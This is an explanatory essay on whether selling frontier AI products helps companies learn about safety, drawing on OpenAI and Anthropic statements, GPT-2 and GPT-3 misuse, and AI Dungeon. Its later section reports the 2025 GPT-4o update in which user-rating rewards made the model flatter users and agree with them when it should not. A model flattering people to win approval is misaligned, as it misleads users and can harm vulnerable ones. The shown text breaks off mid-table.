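# Commercial release of frontier AI models as a source of safety learning

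## The argument that selling AI products teaches their makers about safety

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and all three sell access to their models. Commercial deployment means making a model available to customers or the public as a product that earns revenue or is meant to. The free version of ChatGPT counts because it is part of a product OpenAI runs to make money.

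OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that selling AI products helps make AI safer. They say that customers run into failures that the company's own tests missed, which the company can then learn from, and that customers' payments fund safety research. Critics answer that the need to sell also influences which failures a company looks for, fixes and makes public.

Some of these failures are misuse, meaning harmful use of a model by someone who intends the harm or breaks the provider's rules, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails. Other failures are misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers or users don't intend, without anyone misusing it. A common form is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

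### Apps, APIs and internal use

What a company can learn depends on how people access the model. With a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the company runs everything from the text box to the computers that produce the reply. It has a log of each conversation, linked to an account, and often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating from the user. It can also use those ratings in the reward signal, the score that a model is trained to increase.

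Businesses and developers mostly use an API, the interface through which they build a model into their own products. If a shop runs its customer-service chatbot on Claude this way, Anthropic processes the text, but the shop knows who the customer was and gets the complaint when the bot invents a refund policy. Even very large API logs can therefore omit what happened after a conversation. Business contracts also commonly restrict how long the provider may keep the text and whether it may train on it.

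Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems. The records are detailed and can include every command the model ran and every file it opened. If something looks odd, someone can ask the engineer about it. The drawback is that the users are few, do similar work and mostly mean well. Many are programmers, and presumably hardly any are scammers or lonely young teenagers.

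Production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that users send to a released model, is the company's largest source of evidence about its products, but some evidence comes from outside. Other platforms and the police pass on abuse reports, and journalists publish embarrassing transcripts. People who say a chatbot harmed them sue, and a lawsuit can force the company to release internal documents. Such evidence usually arrives after the harm, but it has the advantage that the company does not choose it.

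### The six premises

For commercial deployment to make later models safer, six things have to be true.

1. Tests before release miss failures.
2. Wide use exposes those failures, and the company notices them.
3. The company turns what it notices into repairs and new tests.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger models.
5. The lessons are worth the harm done while learning them, and there is no cheaper way to get them.
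6. Revenue pays for safety research and for the frontier models that the research needs.

Pre-deployment evaluations test a model's abilities or behaviour before release. Nobody in this debate proposes to drop them, and the question is what to add. OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer. Staged release, which is easily confused with it, means releasing one model in steps, to more users or in larger versions, with a check between steps. A staged release can be useful even if premise 4 is false, because the lessons are used to fix the same model. Iterative deployment needs premise 4 because its purpose is to prepare for a model that does not exist yet.

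Premise 5 is the one people skip most often. Testing it requires counting the harm that users and bystanders suffered while the company was learning, then estimating how much harm would have come from learning the same lessons through paid testers, a small trial, staff use or simulated users. Premise 6 is independent of the others, because a company could learn nothing from its customers and still spend their money on excellent safety research.

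### The arithmetic of rare failures

Simple mathematics supports Premise 1. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 100,000 replies, at random. The chance that *n* independent tests all produce no dangerous reply is 0.99999^*n*, which is very nearly e^(−*n*/100,000). A team that runs 10,000 tests therefore has a roughly 90% chance of missing the flaw. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the team needs about 300,000 tests, the point at which e^(−*n*/100,000) falls to 0.05.

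| Replies examined | Failures to expect | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | about 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* tests in a row find no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, thirty times the example's rate of 1 in 100,000. A popular chatbot produces a million replies in well under a day, and at the example's rate about ten of them will contain the failure.

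So far, none of this requires customers, because a company can generate a million replies on its own computers. Realistic prompts are harder to produce in such numbers. The calculation assumes that test questions resemble the ones people will really ask. If a failure appears only forty messages into a conversation with someone in distress, ten million single-question tests will miss it. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use.

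Testers can also need far fewer tests. If they guess what triggers the failure and write prompts that bring it out once in 100 replies instead of once in 100,000, about 300 tests give them the same 95% chance of catching it. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for failures that nobody has thought of, and much weaker for failures that someone has already described and could look for.

Premise 2 also has a gap, because bad replies go unnoticed in a log until someone looks for them. If ten replies in a million are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding any. An automatic detector does better. Suppose, as a plausible but invented example, that one catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag nine real failures and about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers must read over a thousand flagged replies for each real failure. User complaints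 are cheaper to collect, but if one affected user in a hundred complains, the company will receive about one complaint per ten million replies. Users who enjoy the failure, as people often enjoy flattery, have no reason to complain.

Looking for safety evidence also costs money. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of training and testing runs uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That figure is for research runs, where a model can use tools and do real damage, rather than for ordinary chat, but it gives an idea of the expense. Wide use produces the evidence more or less automatically, but finding it takes a budget and a decision about what to search for.

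### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI gave its plainest version of premises 1 to 3 in April 2023, three weeks after it released GPT-4. The company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It had made a similar claim in 2022, when it reviewed two years of misuse and said that it could not have gained its insights without real-world deployment. The 2023 statement adds that offering its strongest models through its own services and an API let OpenAI watch for misuse, act on it, and build defences against what abusers did rather than what someone had imagined they might do.

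OpenAI had a concrete example for premise 3. Users flagged ChatGPT answers as incorrect, OpenAI used those flags as a main source of data, and GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual content. This is decent evidence that user reports can help fix a model's errors, but weak evidence of how much they helped, because GPT-4 was a stronger model in many ways and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the flags from the effect of everything else. It is also an easy case, because customers want correct answers and OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and sales.

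In the 2023 statement, OpenAI said that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and that later models might need longer. It then called for effective global governance of AI "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", a fairly direct admission that the market can push a company to release too early. OpenAI also said that gradual release gives society time to adjust. This may well be true, but it is a separate benefit, because the public could get used to AI without the companies learning anything from the public.

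The doctrine became a standard part of how OpenAI described itself. In a statement to the US Senate on the company's behalf, Aleksander Madry said that iterative deployment "has driven much of our understanding of AI safety". In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI included among its measures a "data flywheel" for continued safety improvement. The phrase is business jargon for a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use.

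OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gave a reason to believe premise 4, which the company's earlier statements had mostly taken for granted. It contrasts two pictures of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do, might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly changes everything. Companies can then learn little from today's models, and the best they can do is practise for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated care. OpenAI said that it thought this way in 2019, when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses. In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one more in a series of steadily more useful systems. Each system resembles the next, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI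 had since adopted the continuous picture and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

People who quote that line tend to leave out the same document's caveats. OpenAI described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new ways of training. It also expected that some future models might carry unacceptable risks, in which case it might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the AI had developed. So even the most confident version of the company's argument for release stops applying once models become too risky, though OpenAI did not say how it would recognise that point.

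The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticised that omission directly in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agreed that making models available was helpful on balance at the time of writing, but thought that iterative deployment works only if a company uses it partly to find out when to stop. He worried that abilities can grow smoothly while safety methods fail suddenly, and that the failure is likely to come just when models become more dangerous, because one causes the other. He also read the GPT-2 episode differently. Fears about the model did not come true, but he thought that holding it back let OpenAI test those fears while it could still switch the model off, which is what iterative deployment is supposed to do.

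Mowshowitz also objected that the main effects of ChatGPT were to set off a rush of spending on AI, bring OpenAI capital and attention, and help turn the company into a product business. If he is right, an account of premise 5 has to include those effects. A release that taught OpenAI a great deal about misuse but also sped up every competitor may have left less time to use the lessons. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that the continuous view suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to ask for more evidence than the company's word, though it does not make the view wrong.

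### Anthropic in 2023

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and its 2023 case for being a frontier company starts from a different place. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is mainly an argument for building frontier models, with little about selling them. Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
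- Some safety methods work only on large models. One of them is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself against a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can prove it.

The company added in a footnote that access through somebody else's API would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to look inside it or retrain it.

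Anthropic wrote that its evidence about AI came mostly from computational experiments, meaning training runs and evaluations, which hardly involve customers. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap to the best public models had narrowed. For some period, then, Anthropic did safety research on an advanced model with no public users. This counts against any strong form of the claim that a company must sell a model to learn about its safety, but it does not show that Anthropic learned everything it needed that way.

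In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which describes a body of trustees with the power to choose part of the company's board, Anthropic wrote that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that the resources for building them are "greatly aided by commercial success". It also said that it could encourage a "race to the top" among AI companies only if it was a viable company itself. The lawyers who helped design the trust made a stronger claim in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They wrote that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and commercialization.

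Premise 6 therefore depends on three claims: safety research needs frontier models, frontier models need a lot of money, and the money comes from customers. The third claim is the weakest, because money can also come from investors, donors or governments. In 2023 Anthropic itself noted that training a frontier system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which governments paid for. The company also expected the computation behind the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, which would raise the cost. Higher costs make revenue more useful, but revenue still isn't the only possible source of money. Premise 6 also leaves open how much of each dollar goes to safety research and how much to building the next, more powerful model.

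Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay, found the essay unpersuasive for a related reason. He saw no discussion of the incentives of the founders, the funders, the staff or the company as a whole, all of whom would face strong pressure to go faster. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the charge that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. On this account, its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but it later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. It is hard to prove what impression the leaders gave, but premise 6 predicts this kind of drift whatever anyone promised, because customers pay more for the best model than for the second best.

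Anthropic was more candid about incentives in its description of the trust than in the earlier essay. It justified the trust's unusual role in corporate governance by pointing to externalities, the harms or benefits of a transaction to people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they get, but the general public cannot, and Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology. Externalities matter just as much for learning. A company hears that its model has failed a customer through a complaint or a cancelled contract, but if a customer uses the model to defraud a stranger, the stranger may never find out that a model was involved. The people who bear most of the harm in premise 5 can therefore be the least able to supply the information in premise 2.

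### What the companies say now

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment by name. Its July 2026 statement on long-running models, which can work on a task for hours or days without a person stepping in, says that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It describes how the company found failures that its tests had missed, paused access, wrote new tests and restored access. This closely matches premises 1 to 3. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI said it could catch the problems before more people had the model because access was limited and monitored. The argument used in 2023 for giving the public GPT-4 is now also used for having a company try a model on itself first.

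A month later, in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that as models become more capable, the risks of developing and testing them internally grow too. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now wanted stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any such frontier training run continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Learning from the public is still part of the process, but it now comes last, and the company wants much of its evidence before then.

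OpenAI still supports commerce. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November 2026 that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their case for competition supports having many sellers, and it would hold even if no seller learned anything about safety from its buyers.

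Anthropic's position has moved in a similar direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the size of the risk depends on which safeguards developers build, how they test them, how carefully they train a model, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back "when something looks wrong". This is close to the stopping rule that Mowshowitz had found missing at OpenAI. Anthropic has backed this position with some action. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the company has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the quality of alignment, and that Amodei said no specific security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company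 will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that this wait could grow over time.

Those 14 days restrict Anthropic's internal use of its own model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* likewise aims to prevent dangerous use both through the company's products and within the company. In 2023, both companies mostly wrote as if the danger began when a model reached the public. They now treat internal use as a risk to manage too, which complicates the case for learning by use.

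### Use, public use and paid use

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from three claims that sound alike.

People who use a model for real tasks find failures that tests miss, whether or not they are customers. OpenAI's experience in July 2026, which involved no customers, supports this claim.

One claim is that large numbers of public users find failures that a company's staff would miss, because the users are more varied and some are vulnerable or hostile. The 2023 statement about "real ways people misuse our systems" is an example. To support this claim, a company has to point to a failure that public users found and that hired testers and staff using the product had a fair chance to find but did not.

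The hardest claim to support is that paying customers, or a product built to make them pay, reveal something that free public access would not. The claim is somewhat plausible, because a business that builds a model into its payroll system will use it more heavily and for longer than a curious visitor, and will complain in more detail when it breaks. But a university, a public institute or a company running a free trial could also open a model to a large and varied public, keep the logs and study them.

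Evidence for one claim is often used to support another. A company describes a failure that its engineers noticed in-house, and readers conclude that the product had to be on sale for the failure to be found. Or it describes abuse by the public, which does show that outside users matter, and readers assume that charging them matters too. Payment properly belongs under premise 6, because a large public service may need revenue to keep running. In that case, paid use makes public learning possible but is not the source of the learning. This is a respectable argument about funding, and it must be weighed against other ways to fund the same access and against smaller trials that would need less funding.

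### Four possible distortions

The counterargument accepts that companies learn from release but holds that the need to sell can distort what they learn in four ways. First, a company may study the failures that bother its customers and neglect those that harm people who never pay it anything. Counts of what companies publish offer a partial way to check for this. Second, a company may judge safety by numbers it already collects to run the business, such as ratings and returning users, so that a model scores well with the very people it is harming. Third, it may end testing because a rival has launched, or delay a repair that would make the product less popular. OpenAI and Anthropic have both conceded that this pressure exists, OpenAI in its remark about cutting corners and Anthropic when it wrote that its trust could keep leaders from putting "being the first to market" above everything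 else. Fourth, a company may report the lessons that make it look careful and withhold those that would help a plaintiff, a regulator or a competitor. All four can happen without anybody lying, though wanting to make money does not automatically lead to any of them. The fourth is the most difficult for outsiders, because most of what the public knows about the lessons of release comes from the companies that released the models.

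## GPT-2 and GPT-3: misuse that OpenAI had not predicted

GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and anyone can now download far stronger models for free. The two models matter here because OpenAI's belief in learning from release grew out of them. The company's oldest evidence for premises 1 to 3 is its experience of running GPT-3 for customers. Its former head of policy research was still disputing its account of GPT-2 in 2025.

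### Releasing GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 and GPT-3 both continued whatever text they were given. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but in February 2019 OpenAI published only a much weaker version with 124 million. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses OpenAI feared from the full version: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong one.

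*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics in the field to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some of them said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research cannot go on for long without considering how people might misuse what it releases.

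In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release and gave outside researchers early access to the biggest versions.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | no score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four partners that OpenAI brought in to study the models under a non-commercial agreement. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI became more inclined to publish the largest version because it scored only slightly higher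 for credibility than the one before it.

OpenAI staff also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the staff found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but found no direct misuse. It adds that state-backed groups would be much harder to spot.

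OpenAI published five findings with the final version of GPT-2, and only one, the lack of strong evidence of misuse, depended on the public having the model. The other four, on how credible people found its text, its use for propaganda, the detection of its output and its biases, came from partners and staff with private access. The evidence about misuse was weak because people who downloaded GPT-2 ran it on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they did.

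Solaiman and colleagues did make one good prediction, seven months before OpenAI launched its own API. They wrote that getting convincing template messages out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human work, which gave someone a reason to build a public API that would let unskilled people misuse such a model.

### Selling GPT-3 behind a waitlist

OpenAI called the GPT-3 API its "first commercial product". It began in June 2020 as a private beta for selected users. The first two months were free, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

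OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it, as it had done with GPT-2. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Few outsiders could afford to run such a large model themselves. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who abused the API, whereas it could not recall a published model. Only the third reason bears on safety learning, and it depends on hosting the model, which a company can do without charging.

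Before an app went live, OpenAI reviewed it and asked who would use it, how open-ended it was, and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI worried most about apps that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Quotas and rate limits capped how much text a customer could generate and how fast. Developers without access joined a waitlist, which OpenAI ended in November 2021, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). VentureBeat reported that as of March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were already using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, which produced 4.5 billion words a day.

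### What OpenAI said it learned

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had built its guidelines and detection systems mainly around risks it expected, such as misleading political content. OpenAI then caught and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam that promoted dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

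OpenAI distinguished between misuse it had not anticipated and misuse it had anticipated but not in such volume. Spam belongs in the second group. OpenAI had named it as a danger in 2019 and banned it when the API launched, but underestimated how much there would be. A laboratory test can show that a model writes good spam, but not how many people will want to send it. This is probably the best argument for learning from real users.

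OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer texts showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, were the greater risk. The finding was convenient for OpenAI, since customers presumably disliked the cap, and OpenAI gave no numbers to support it. It is still plausible, because a length cap does not hinder a spammer who wants to generate many short posts.

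The third lesson was about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Some measured only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm under the label "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, though customers were asking GPT-3 to write. OpenAI built its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harassment or self-harm, and used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models. This is a clear example of premise 3. It also gives limited support to premise 4, because classifiers built with GPT-3's users in mind can filter the training data for its successor. The paper does not report how much safer the later models became as a result.

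OpenAI also admitted mistakes. It had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It had also been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

### The AI Dungeon episode

The review omits one of the most serious known cases. AI Dungeon was a text adventure game in which a player typed an action and a language model wrote what happened next. The startup Latitude launched it in December 2019 on the freely available GPT-2 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that in April 2021 OpenAI's new monitoring system found players generating stories about sexual encounters involving children.

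This was the kind of open-ended app that OpenAI had said was most vulnerable to misuse. Yet Latitude, whose game OpenAI had used in its marketing, was exempt from the content filters that most customers had to use. OpenAI may have gone easy on a showcase customer, or it may have granted the exemption because filters that block sex and violence would have spoiled an adventure game for adults. About nine months passed between the game's move to GPT-3 and the discovery.

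Latitude's account differs. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude itself noticed the stories in early 2021 and went to OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them. Wired found that players had already posted public warnings in the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI could therefore have learned of the failure from the forums of the best-known game built on its model, before it had a single API customer.

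Much of the burden of the repair fell on players. Latitude rushed out a filter that flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop", its staff read private stories, and an automatic system banned some people by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text the model had written, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2022 review, later called the episode a crisis in an essay that appeared as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, and confirmed that the AI sometimes started the sexual content. In November 2021 OpenAI banned adult content from the API altogether because its systems could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones.

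OpenAI clearly learned from this. The 2022 review mentions that erotic content accompanied misuse, but it does not describe what happened here. Since the review presents lessons from customers, its omission of the most embarrassing customer is a fair example of selective reporting.

### InstructGPT and the claim that safety sells

The 2022 review also argued that safety and sales can support each other, and its main example was InstructGPT. GPT-3 only continued text, so if someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a child, it might reply with more questions like that one. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 on them. It then had people rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used the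 predictions as the reward for further training.

People who compared the outputs preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The new models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. VentureBeat reported that customers were already choosing InstructGPT for about half of the API's traffic before OpenAI made it the default. OpenAI said that the work came out of research on long-term alignment and that commercial considerations had not originally motivated it.

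Customers also contributed to the research, because many of the training prompts came from the API. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers classed about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, which academic tests tend to favour. This is useful information about what people want from a language model, and it would be hard to guess in a laboratory.

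The example shows a commercial incentive to fix misalignment, but not to prevent misuse. Customers wanted a model that did what they asked, and a spammer wants that too. OpenAI's researchers told VentureBeat that InstructGPT was still open to misuse if a user instructed it to give harmful advice. Fixing misalignment helps sales because misalignment annoys the paying customer, but misuse often hurts someone else, and in those cases the customer may prefer the less safe model.

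OpenAI wrote that synergies between safety and commercial value "will not always occur" and gave two reasons. More powerful systems may take longer to test and align, so the company may have to give up immediate profits. What is good for a user may also be bad for everybody else. For example, automated copywriting can help the copywriter but fill the internet with junk. OpenAI said it would keep investing in safety when it conflicted with commercial value. InstructGPT could not test that promise, because it involved no such conflict.

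### What a free trial would have shown

"Hundreds of actors" is nearly the only figure in the review for the amount of misuse, and nobody can turn it into a rate. If it means 300 of 30,000 developers, 1% of customers were abusing the product. If it includes people who used the customers' apps, the rate could be far lower, since AI Dungeon alone had more than 20,000 players a day. The figure also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to catch. The review said OpenAI was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, and OpenAI has recommended that developers publish what they learn about safety and misuse, but readers have to take much of the review on trust.

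OpenAI also chose who got access, decided what counted as misuse and judged its own response. GPT-3 had no neutral board to decide who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, had already proposed such a "staged release board" so that auditors need not fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

The users were also a filtered group for most of the period. OpenAI kept a waitlist for about 17 of the 21 months between the API's launch and the review, and it screened apps before they went live, so the tens of thousands of developers were people it had approved. Some of the learning needed far fewer users. The test of the output cap involved a small number of customers, and a university could have run much the same test with volunteers.

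A non-commercial pilot could therefore have shown that the cap did little and that the benchmarks were a poor match for real prompts. It would probably also have found the problem in AI Dungeon if it had let ordinary people play with the model, because players found that problem on GPT-2. The medical spam would have been harder to find, because spammers do not volunteer for research pilots and asking participants to sign an agreement mostly attracts people who will follow it.

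GPT-2 is an example of that weakness. OpenAI's partners studied disinformation, extremism, bias and detection, subjects that already worried OpenAI. None of the four partners was looking into fake cures or erotic games. A pilot with chosen experts tends to find the dangers its organisers had in mind, and OpenAI needed strangers with their own purposes to find the others. Those strangers did not have to be paying customers. A free service with the same logs would also have drawn spammers, quite possibly more of them, though somebody would have had to pay for the computers.

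### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, Brundage, who had left OpenAI, publicly accused it of rewriting this history. OpenAI had just published the statement attributing its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage replied that none of the caution had rested on that belief (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which in his view was already iterative deployment.

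The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In its announcement, OpenAI discussed fake news and spam and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. He was a little generous about the plan, however, because in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a change of position in May. In the terms used here, GPT-2 was more a staged release than iterative deployment, because OpenAI was mainly deciding what to do with larger versions of the same model. The lessons carried over badly to GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The near absence of visible misuse of GPT-2 gave little warning of the hundreds of people OpenAI would later have to stop from misusing GPT-3. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases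 and small changes between them.

Brundage worried that treating OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a mistake would put the burden of proof on people who want to delay a release. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company would "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 may have been the right decision even though the model proved harmless. To use invented numbers, suppose that in February 2019 full release had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and that waiting nine months would have prevented half of that harm. Since 5% of one half is one fortieth, the delay was worth it if the harm would have been more than 40 times as bad as the wait, even though nothing would have gone wrong in 19 cases out of 20.

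The amount of proof to demand before a release should also depend on whether the company can undo it. Mowshowitz argued that a company can responsibly move faster with a model it hosts than with one it publishes, because it has better options if something goes wrong. By that standard, OpenAI was right to be slower with GPT-2, which it could never take back, than with GPT-3. But switching off an API does not help people it has already harmed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, goes much further. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, a company should not build superintelligence until it knows how to avoid that outcome.

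Requiring critics to prove danger before a release also has a practical problem. If real use reveals what tests miss, the best evidence of danger appears only after release, in logs that the company controls, so critics cannot get it beforehand. But a company cannot prove that a model is completely safe either, since no number of clean tests rules out a rare failure. In a staged release, the company has to show less. It uses its logs to provide evidence that the next small step is safe enough.

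## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They liked it, so the company released it to everyone. OpenAI had to withdraw it within days because it praised people extravagantly and agreed with them when it should not have. The release was staged, but the favorable result of the small trial was misleading.

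The episode also complicates the lesson of InstructGPT, because customers may enjoy this kind of misalignment.

OpenAI published two explanations of the update in one week, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes events inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

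### How users' ratings entered the training

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a base model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, the reward-driven training also used for InstructGPT. The reward combines several signals, some measuring whether an answer is correct or safe and others whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. Neither of its accounts includes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery came from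 the ratings.

A user clicks thumbs-up moments after reading a reply, before finding out whether the advice was any good, so the click records immediate approval. Training then makes the approved kind of reply more common. People tend to approve of replies that praise them or take their side, so the model gradually praises and agrees with users more, although nobody at OpenAI asked for this.

An invented example shows how a new signal can change which reply scores higher. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter. The main signal gives the honest reply 8 points and the flattering one 6, while the new ratings signal gives them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The two replies tie when ratings make up one third, and a team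 that adjusts several settings at once could pass that point without noticing.

Average ratings can also rise while some users come to serious harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people rate replies from 1 to 10 and everyone gives the old version a 7. A more flattering version averages 7.2 among 98% of users. The other 2% are harmed, perhaps because the model praised their decision to stop taking a medicine, and they all give it a 1. The new average is 0.98 × 7.2 + 0.02 × 1, or about 7.08, which is still higher than the old version's even though the harmed users gave the lowest score possible.

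In practice, users harmed by the flattery might not rate it badly, since it felt good at the time and the harm may come weeks later. If flattery gives 98 people one unit of pleasure each and does 100 units of harm to each of two others, the group is 102 units worse off in total, while the company's chart shows satisfaction going up.

### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. These included offline tests, which run a model on fixed prompts without live users, and A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one.

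| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
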